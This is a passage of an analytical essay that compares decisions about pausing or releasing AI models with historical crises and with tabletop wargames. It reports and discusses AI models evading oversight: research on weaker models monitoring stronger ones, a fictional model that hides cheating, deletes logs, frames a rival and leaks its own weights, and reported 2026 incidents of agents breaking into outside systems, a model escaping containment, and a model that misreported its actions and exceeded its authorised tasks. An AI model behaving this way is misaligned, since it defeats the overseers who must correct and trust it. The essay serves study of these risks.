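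The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the same decisions in *Analogies at War* (1992). He found that officials used analogies to work out what to do, not only to defend choices they had already made. They inferred from the Korean War that American troops could save South Vietnam, but that attacking North Vietnam too hard would bring in China. This helps explain why Johnson chose gradual escalation over withdrawal or an all-out attack. George Ball, a senior official who opposed escalation, instead saw Korea as a reason to stay out of long, limited wars.

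Neustadt and May thought ExComm handled analogies unusually well. Its members compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and Donato says the comparison helped turn Kennedy against a strike. Cuba in 1962 was very different from Hawaii in 1941, but the moral objection depended on only one similarity, an attack without warning. An analogy can therefore be useful even when the two cases differ in many ways. Checking a lesson drawn from it means checking the particular similarities that lesson depends on.

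### Theory and evidence

The physicists at Los Alamos could put an upper limit on how fast nitrogen would burn. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a trained model will do, though some are trying to measure parts of the problem. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by Engels, Baek, Tegmark and colleagues (2025), estimates how often weaker AI models could keep a stronger one in check.

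Researchers had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tried to catch or contain a "Houdini". In one, Houdini hid a flaw in a computer program and the Guard inspected the code. The researchers gave each model an Elo score in both roles, as in chess, and studied how the scores rose with general ability. They then calculated the chance of success for a chain of checks, in which each model that passes goes on to check a stronger one. Every check has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is the product of the chances for each check.

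The estimates assume a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first Guard and the last Houdini. A chess player with that advantage would be expected to win about ten games in eleven. The estimated success rates were 9.4 per cent in a simulated escape, 10 per cent for the hidden code, 13.5 per cent in the party game Mafia and 51.7 per cent in debates. A judge who chose between the debaters at random would be right half the time, so the debate figure is less impressive than it looks.

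Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simplified and that they had to tell the models to deceive. They hope that more realistic tests will produce a real Compton constant. (They give Compton's own figure as 3 in 100,000, ten times the one Buck printed.) But even a constant from those tests would be a best estimate, like the predicted yield of Castle Bravo, not an upper limit like the one in LA-602.

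The evidence may also be worse. Unlike the sunlight that caused Petrov's false alarm, a capable model might respond to being observed and behave well only during tests. In the AI Futures Project's story about three competing American companies, NeuroMorph sees its model cheating less often, then finds that the model has mostly become better at hiding it. Agent-4 later removes incriminating entries from its own logs and casts suspicion on the rival model that is testing it. The story is fiction, so it can illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is.

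When a model may be deceiving its developers, the Cuban Missile Crisis is a better match than Petrov's alarm, because Soviet planners also tried to deceive the people watching them, though they could not alter the American reconnaissance photographs. AI developers have an advantage that ExComm and Petrov lacked, because they can make isolated copies of a model and put the same question to each copy a thousand times. But this helps only while the developers, and not the model, control the machines and the records.

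### Whether AI offers a single decisive moment

The Trinity test took place on a particular date, as a missile launch would have. An AI model is trained over months, used inside the company, and then released to a few customers before it reaches the public. These stages give a developer several chances to stop, much as the graded rules after Asilomar let biologists resume the safer work first. They also make it easy to put off the decision, because each step looks small compared with the last. In *AI 2027*, for example, the committee votes when Agent-4 is already doing most of OpenBrain's research.

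Some researchers think there may be no decisive moment. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, caused directly by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In the second kind, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption compound and weaken society until it collapses after an event it could once have survived. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that people could gradually lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, until institutions no longer serve them.

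If an AI disaster can result from many small decisions, a committee could decide wisely in every vote and still fail to prevent it. Each decision to replace some workers or automate an office might be reasonable, but nobody would be responsible for their combined effect.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that both accounts leave out opposition. He argues that the feedback loops they describe only make the danger worse, as though people would watch their position decline without organising against it. He expects conflict over AI to make events branch, reverse or change suddenly, perhaps before very powerful systems exist. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail.

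This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth decline, but it does little to support the comparison with ExComm. Jedlička's turning points would come from mass movements and changes in public opinion, which a committee might have little control over. He also describes how people could resist, but doesn't show that they would do so in time.

Even if each new model does bring a decisive moment, there will be many of them. The physicists had to answer the question about nitrogen only once, because nitrogen doesn't change between tests. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, argues that a civilisation has to solve alignment "over and over again". Engels and colleagues give a formula for this. If a system that could permanently escape control appears once in every period τ, and each time the chance of losing control is *p*, then

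chance of still having control after time *t* = (1 − *p*)^(*t*/τ)

If *p* is 2 per cent and a new model appears every six months, the chance of keeping control falls to one half after about 34 models, or 17 years. Releasing models half as often would double that time. The formula assumes a constant risk, which is probably optimistic if each model is more capable than the last.

### Stopping and starting again

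Berg and his colleagues could stop their experiments, wait seven months and carry on. An AI developer that stops may not get its lead back, but if it carries on, it may be unable to recall its model. Losing the ability to recall a model is more clearly permanent than losing a lead, because anyone with enough computers and a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) can run it. In the AI Futures Project's story, Agent-4 arranges for its weights to appear on public websites and underground forums. Officials get them removed from the main sites, but by then any government with enough computing power can run the model.

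A lost lead may matter less than executives claim. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them too. But he also thinks a pause can't simply be undone, because the world would keep adding computing power. If an agreement broke down, the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much. He therefore wants the parties to destroy any data centres built after the deal if it collapses.

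The Soviets were finishing their missile sites while Kennedy waited, so ExComm also faced a risk from delay, though a milder one than an AI company would face if it paused while its rivals continued. The blockade still kept Kennedy's options open. A pause by one AI company would do the same for that company only if its rivals could not use the time to gain a lasting advantage.

### More parties, with different motives

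Kennedy needed an answer from Khrushchev, but stopping AI development could require agreement from several companies and governments. In early 2027 in the AI Futures Project's story, three American companies are within a month of one another, a Chinese company is about six months behind, and both governments are involved. If five developers each had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to stop, whatever the others did, the chance that all five would stop would be 0.8⁵, or about a third. Real developers would watch one another, so one company's decision to agree or refuse might lead the rest to do the same.

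Rivals can also provide a check that Los Alamos did not have. In the story, the president orders two companies to have their models test each other. The results are ambiguous, but he shuts down Agent-4 because it is "more likely than not to be misaligned". By then the Chinese company has a stolen copy, so even a correct American decision doesn't remove the risk.

These companies also have motives that General Groves lacked. He wanted a result before Truman met Stalin, while the executives in the story want revenue and investment to build more data centres. They release new models early, and an error by NeuroMorph's model kills four hospital patients. NeuroMorph then withdraws the model and raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4 to 9 per cent.

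Revenue can therefore also be a reason for caution, at least after a failure that customers notice. Nielsen points to aviation, where deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years. He expects markets to do much worse when harm is slow to appear or falls on other people. A model that hid its aims would be an extreme case of delayed harm, and a company could sell it profitably as long as it behaved well.

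Wartime and commercial motives can also overlap. Jedlička notes that the American government sees leadership in AI as important for its military dominance, and that China funds AI research partly for military purposes. Executives may have to satisfy investors while worrying about a foreign enemy.

### Leaded petrol as a rival comparison

The best reason to study the four cases is that the people in them behaved much like people making decisions about AI. In both, a few people decide, often in secret and while afraid of a rival, and some of them built the thing they are judging. Trinity differs most from AI in its underlying theory, but all of this was true at Los Alamos for most of the war.

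Critics of the comparison can argue that slow industrial failures fit better. Nielsen's examples include asbestos and leaded petrol. The inventors of leaded petrol meant to help people, the benefits looked large, and the harm was easy to dispute. Companies sold it for profit, and the people who breathed the lead had not agreed to it. This case is much closer to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk than to the missile crisis. It also suggests different remedies, such as long-term monitoring by independent scientists and making sellers pay for harm to others.

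The comparison is imperfect because an AI system might hide from tests or resist being withdrawn, and lead could do neither. The history of leaded petrol also includes a point where events could have gone differently. American sales stopped in 1925 after workers making the additive died. A government committee then found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. Some drivers were still using leaded petrol in 2021. The pause held, but the committee reached the wrong conclusion. None of the four famous cases includes a failure like that, so this one is also worth studying for anyone planning an AI pause.

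The table lists the similarity each lesson depends on. New evidence could change the judgements in the last column. For instance, a working theory of how training shapes a model's aims would make Trinity a much better guide.

| Lesson | Likeness it depends on | How well the likeness holds for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the worst case before acting (Trinity) | A theory that limits what could happen | Only for models too weak to do serious harm |
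| Pause together, then resume in stages (Asilomar) | Stopping is cheap, and rivals stop too | Poorly, while developers compete for revenue or a lead |
| Start with a step that can be undone (Cuba) | Waiting keeps other options open | Well for isolating a model, unless a rival gains a lasting lead; not once its weights have spread |
| Do not act on one alarm alone (Petrov) | A second, independent source, and a wait that is survivable | Only if the model can't influence that source or do irreversible harm in the meantime |
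| Prepare and rehearse before the crisis (Allison, Sagan) | Large organisations carry out the decision | Well |
| Keep the leader's preference out of the early discussion (Janis) | A small group with a dominant leader | Well for companies run by a founder |
| Do not rely on a clean record (the luck view) | A rare disaster and few trials | Well, and more so when each model is more capable than the last |

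## How AI companies and governments have decided so far

AI companies have had to decide whether to hold back a model that worried them, and whether to stop training while they investigated what had gone wrong. As far as outsiders know, none of these decisions had stakes as high as the vote on Agent-4, but they are still the best evidence of how real developers behave when rivals are close and test results are unclear.

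Most of that evidence comes from the companies themselves. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published minutes of the meetings where it made these decisions. Readers have little except the participants' own accounts, much as students of the missile crisis did before the release of Kennedy's tapes.

### Sam Altman's removal and return

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two, Altman and Greg Brockman, the president, took no part. Microsoft, the largest investor, heard only minutes before the public did.

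Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he deeply regretted what he had done. Within five days Altman had a deal to return, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who kept his seat.

There is little evidence that this was a cautious board's attempt to stop a reckless executive, although many people remember it that way. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events and concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not worry about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. That conclusion should be treated with some caution because WilmerHale was working for the new board. But Emmett Shear, whom the old board had chosen as interim chief executive, also said that the directors had not acted over any specific disagreement about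 safety.

Toner has since said the directors kept their plan secret because Altman would have done everything he could to defeat it, and she was probably right. But ExComm used its six days of secrecy to compare options, while the directors, according to WilmerHale, acted quickly, without a full inquiry or hearing Altman's side. They had the legal power to dismiss him but no workable plan for a company whose staff would leave with him.

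### Anthropic's promise to pause

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published plans for safety work and on reports about its models' risks. Under earlier versions, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" proposed changes to the policy and the board approved them.

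Anthropic changed a rule about future models, though no alarm or deadline forced it to. Its main reason seems to have been that its rivals were not bound by a similar rule.

The old rule called for a pause if safeguards were inadequate, and the new one adds the condition that Anthropic must be well ahead. In the AI Futures Project's story about three American companies within a month of one another, a rule like this would not make any of them stop. If every developer adopted it, nobody would pause in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

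Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause on the condition that its rivals did too. Its defenders can reasonably say that pausing alone might only hand the lead to a less careful company, and that a promise Anthropic would break under pressure is worse than none, because other people might rely on it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved in that direction seven months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that in October Anthropic gave staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, "employee-like access" to its systems.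 The access excluded some subjects, including the design of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic also stopped some work after weakening its promise. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August 2026, that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations during tests. So a company may pause without having promised to. But these pauses were partial and short, so they don't show that Anthropic would stop its main work while a rival carried on.

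### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI has had a written safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, since December 2023. It sets levels of dangerous capability and the precautions that go with them. A model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
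- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, from expert assessments and a few days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

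OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as a reason for precautions, much as Konopinski and his colleagues chose the more dangerous value whenever they were unsure. The executives in *AI 2027* instead take their uncertainty about Agent-4 as a reason to continue. But OpenAI had an easier choice than they did, because it could keep developing Astra under tighter controls and nobody was proposing to give the model up.

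By 1 September the company had decided that Astra reached the Critical level but that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. In tests that tried to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other tests gave the models a very hard task to see whether they would attack the systems around them instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra in none.

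A result of zero is reassuring only if OpenAI ran enough tests and Astra acts the same way when nobody is testing it. If OpenAI ran 100 tests, a model that misbehaved 3 per cent of the time would still pass all of them about one time in twenty, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity features.

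The company faced conflicting pressures. It had a product to sell, but its agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) had recently attacked another company. Lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website.

OpenAI met half of Kent's demand that standards come before results. It had defined a Critical model more than two years before it built one, but it had no comparable definition of adequate safeguards. *Path to Astra* concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but OpenAI was judging its own work and gave no number. It was also changing the policy while applying it, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August. The changes announced so far had made the rules stricter, but a developer that can rewrite its threshold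 mid-case could also loosen it.

### Two pauses in training

In July, during a cybersecurity test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and tests continued. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing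 Down Its AI Training* (2026) adds that the company moved resources towards safety.

OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Both claims come from the company itself, but a developer racing its rivals would notice an increase of that size.

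On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training reached an outside chatbot, although it was supposed to have no live internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have shut down automatically, but it continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. In August OpenAI had told its staff to pause any activity that set off the most serious kind of alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert was of that kind, staff missed the limit by about two hours.

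On Friday 25 September, OpenAI widened the halt to all other training and testing of its most capable models, and to their use with tools, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). That day the company had also disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future.

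*OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though its training had correctly penalised the behaviour, and planned a new run instead. This was more cautious than OpenBrain's choice in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where the staff keep Agent-4 and train the warning signs away.

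The pause ended on 1 October. The public learned this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the incident on 20 September. If the wider halt began on 25 September, it lasted six days.

OpenAI spent the pause using teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems. They found several, including flaws in software that many other organisations use, and the company fixed these before it restarted. The pause was therefore useful even though it was short. OpenAI has a better case for this than the biologists of 1975 do, because there was little harm for their safeguards to prevent.

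OpenAI has not said who decided that the fixes were good enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that an internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review such decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, so it is unclear whether either body approved the restart. No outside group seems to have checked the fixes before the restart. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them that it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but in late October they said they had not verified this.

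### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its leading model, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

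Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin and that Anthropic launched a new model the same day, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to go ahead with the release. But a release that went wrong would have been unusually damaging, because a Senate subcommittee was to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks.

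This is the clearest case of a company holding back a model because of how it behaved and not only because of what it could do. OpenAI had not reversed the decision by 18 November, when *Managing frontier AI risk* still described GPT-6.1 Astra as held back. But OpenAI gave up less than the headlines suggested, because customers still had a new model, GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for less than a month, and the company plans to train the base of the cancelled version further for later releases.

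The evidence was also easier to act on than the evidence about Agent-4, because the testers saw GPT-6.1 Astra misreport its actions and didn't have to infer hidden aims from strange results. A model that deceived people more skilfully might have scored better on the same tests and gone on sale.

The failure also weakens the reassurance OpenAI gave four weeks earlier in *Path to Astra*, which called Astra the company's most aligned model to date and stressed that it stayed within its authorised scope. The next version did worse at staying within scope, so a developer can't rely on tests of an earlier version to judge a new one.

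OpenAI now says it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. If the company follows this policy, the first review would give it a formal chance to stop a model that, like Agent-4, never goes on sale.

### Three researchers who objected

No single person's objection is known to have decided any of these cases. The closest recent parallel to Petrov is a group of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day training resumed, though nobody has shown that the two events are connected.

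According to the Hindustan Times, the three say they had warned colleagues about new model designs that would write out less of their reasoning, making them harder to monitor. Korbak had also complained that METR would not get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns". It suspected a leak to an outside researcher. The researcher and the three all deny passing on any confidential information.

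Outsiders can't tell who is right. The two sides were not far apart on the danger, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly worried about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Whatever the true reason, the effect on other staff may be the same. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. The Soviet army created a similar problem when it reprimanded Petrov.

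### The White House accord and the talks with China

In May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an order letting federal agencies review new AI models before release, if the developers agreed. CIO Dive reports that he dropped it on the day of the signing because he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

Four months later, Trump accepted something similar in spirit. On 29 September, he signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's report on the signing.

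The accord got rival groups to sign the same document, which Szilard could not do in 1939. But it didn't require any of them to stop anything. OpenAI already had a board committee for safety, and Anthropic had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so signing required little change from at least those two. Some signatories may also hope that the accord will make a law less likely, as many biologists hoped after Asilomar. However, an OpenAI spokesperson has said that government frameworks are needed to set broad standards.

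Trump had met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, a few days earlier. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to hold regular talks on AI. The American announcement of 25 September also included a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the next exchange was due by November. The Los Angeles Times says Trump agreed to share information on dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

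The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the missile crisis. If an AI agent acted without orders, in a case like Maultsby's stray U-2, one government could use the channel to tell the other quickly. The channel would not slow a race. A pause that included Chinese developers would need an agreement on training, and neither Washington nor Beijing has announced one.

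### Which historical patterns fit

The table gives the closest historical pattern for each decision, together with the main reason to doubt the match.

| Decision | Closest pattern | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's removal and return | Bargaining, because staff and investors could undo a legal decision | The removal itself came from four people acting in secret |
| Anthropic's new policy | Self-restraint, withdrawn because rivals had not joined | Anthropic still paused some work six months later |
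| Release of GPT-6 Astra | Routine, since a policy from 2023 set the steps | New tests, not the policy, raised the alarm |
| OpenAI's two training pauses | Self-restraint | Each followed an incident, and OpenAI alone decided when to resume |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Self-restraint, based on tests before release | Lawsuits and a Senate hearing made release risky for the company too |
| White House accord and talks with China | Bargaining | Little is public about what either side gave up |

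Prior analysis has the weakest record. The safety case that failed in September most resembled LA-602, because OpenAI wrote down why training was safe before starting it. But LA-602's conclusion would have held despite a large error about nitrogen, whereas OpenAI's argument depended heavily on one false assumption about internet access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the incident, sensibly argues that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It admits that such documents can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

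The pauses count as self-restraint, but a weaker kind than the biologists'. Unlike Berg and his colleagues, OpenAI stopped only after its agents had reached other people's systems, and it stopped alone. But it did give up work it wanted to do while its rivals were releasing models. The pauses were short, like the halts on recombinant DNA and H5N1.

Outsiders can't yet judge how well these groups deliberated, because a company's blog post would look the same whether members debated carefully or quickly agreed with the chief executive. To tell the difference, outsiders would need drafts, votes and estimates that members wrote before they heard their leader's view.

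Routine may seem to explain more than it does, for a similar reason. A company has more reason to describe a decision as the application of a policy than to publish an argument between its safety staff and its sales staff. The bargaining of November 2023 became public only because the losing side could not keep it private, and there may have been as much bargaining over Astra.

Luck probably played a part in both incidents that led to the pauses. OpenAI's controls could not have limited the attack on Hugging Face during the week when nobody at the company knew about it. In September a person stopped the run, but only after the automatic shutdown had failed. The model had used its two and a half hours of access to look for the answer to a research question, but a model with a more harmful goal would have had the same amount of time to pursue it.

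## What simulated AI crises add

OpenAI's pauses show how one company reacts when its models misbehave, but no company or government is known to have faced a choice as grave as the vote on Agent-4. A tabletop exercise, in which people play decision-makers in an invented crisis, is the closest anyone can come to watching such a choice. Organisers can record the whole argument, as Kennedy did with his advisers, and rerun the same crisis with different people.

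### How an exercise runs

The AI Futures Project's game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. According to the group's *About Us* page, the game begins in April 2027 in the group's own story, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes a game in which he played the AI. The other players included a US president, his chief of staff, and one man who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI became more capable as the rounds went on. Its values were set by dice at the start. Adler's AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival above the good of humanity if it had to choose.

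A facilitator, or umpire, keeps such a game plausible. In the Cold War games described in a book extract published by Macmillan, the umpire ruled out impossible actions, and no side could have perfect intelligence on its enemy. An AI game can similarly hide the dice result from the other players, so they have to judge the AI by its behaviour.

RAND, an American research organisation that ran political and military games in the 1950s, now runs shorter exercises that look more like a meeting of ExComm. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the format. Ten to 16 people play senior members of the National Security Council for two hours, and a facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss which responses to recommend to the president. In a second turn the crisis changes,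 usually for the worse, and they reconsider their recommendations.

### What the organisers have published

| Exercise | Games | Players | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 over four years | Usually four teams | Governments and companies compete to build advanced AI |
| AI Futures Project | More than 30 | 8–14 a game | An AI race that starts in April 2027 of the group's story |
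| RAND, Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 in all | A huge cyberattack turns out to be the work of AI agents that nobody controls |
| RAND, Two Moonshots | 6 | Normally 10–16 a game | China starts a $200 billion AI programme, then an American company claims to have got there first |
| RAND Europe and partners | 3 | 15–20 a game | Criminals exploit a government-backed AI model |

RAND has played many more games than the table includes. Rich Girven, of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a game, that is about 13 players each time. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts its total in the hundreds. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.)

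Intelligence Rising has the longest published record. Players act for governments such as the United States and China, or for companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, in games of four to five hours. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of the people who ran the games. It reports that races were destabilising, and that players repeatedly made international agreements that proved hard to keep. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) adds that states which fell behind sometimes resorted to force. These findings depend on what the facilitators noticed, so they may give too much weight to the most memorable games.

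Most of the AI Futures Project's games end with superintelligence. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a world war. Sometimes the governments hardly react and the leading company gains power at their expense. The team said about 25 games informed *AI 2027*, though its *About Us* page mentions only "more than a dozen". The team does not say how often players slowed down, raced or bargained, and the endings alone don't show this, because players could have paused for a while in a game that still ended in superintelligence.

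### What moved the players

Two Moonshots comes closest to the choice between racing and slowing down. In *Infinite Potential*, a report in the same series, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder the Chinese programme or speed up the American one. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage also wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The report's summary doesn't give the number of players on each side.

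The players disagreed even though they all had the same briefing, so more information about the Chinese programme might not have led them to agree. They disagreed partly about which outcome would be worse, and better tests of AI models would not settle that.

In Robot Insurgency, the response depended on whom the players blamed. In the first turn, hijacked vehicles, drones and other machines had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States would have to move quickly to deter China around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They could not prepare to fight China while working closely with it.

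A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's computers. A group that had confronted China in the first turn would have damaged the relationship it now needed. Players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was guilty, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they were inclined to act more aggressively when they feared further attacks, even without knowing who the attacker was.

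All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if only three in four such groups would want a shutdown, all four would want one about a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). RAND also changed the scenario slightly between runs.

### Whether play predicts behaviour

Cold War records offer one way to check such games against real decisions. Senior American officials played many games that included a possible nuclear war. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used the declassified records of these games and found that the players decided against launching nuclear attacks. They feared retaliation, but they also worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. Leaders in real crises since 1945 have held back too. Ludvik (2019), reviewing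 Pauly's study in *Article Review 120*, writes that the historical answer to the title's question is "an almost unqualified no".

This is encouraging for people who run games, because the officials showed restraint even though nobody could really die. But restraint in an AI race requires someone to act, because Agent-4 otherwise keeps running. Pauly's evidence suggests that officials would avoid starting a catastrophe on purpose. It is much less useful for predicting whether they would stop profitable work because of an ambiguous warning.

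Written scenarios may be less reliable than games. The article *Politically unthinkable* asks why nuclear weapons get used in strategists' scenarios when nobody has used them since 1945, and argues that scenarios should include the political difficulty of using them. Writers of an AI scenario could overlook similar obstacles, which experienced officials might raise if they played it as a game.

Who or what plays a wargame matters. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) points out that many of RAND's early players had fled or lived through the Second World War, and treats their physical presence at the table as important to how they played. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the American military later tried replacing human players with computer models, nuclear use in the games increased.

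Lamparth and colleagues compared people with language models in one crisis game. They had 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, advise a president about Chinese militia boats near an American carrier group. The teams first set rules for a new AI-guided weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it killed some of the Chinese crews by mistake. The teams then had to choose a response. The researchers gave the same game to three OpenAI models, each simulating whole teams.

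The oldest model, GPT-3.5, chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The models could also be more aggressive. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often. The simulated players debated in what the researchers called "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

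All three models are now old, and newer ones may play differently. Organisers would still have to show that a model plays like an official before using it to replace one. Language models would make it cheap to run thousands of games, but if the models behaved unlike people, the extra games would only show more precisely how the models behave. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by the CIA and the investment firm In-Q-Tel in which people still play, with or against characters run by language models.

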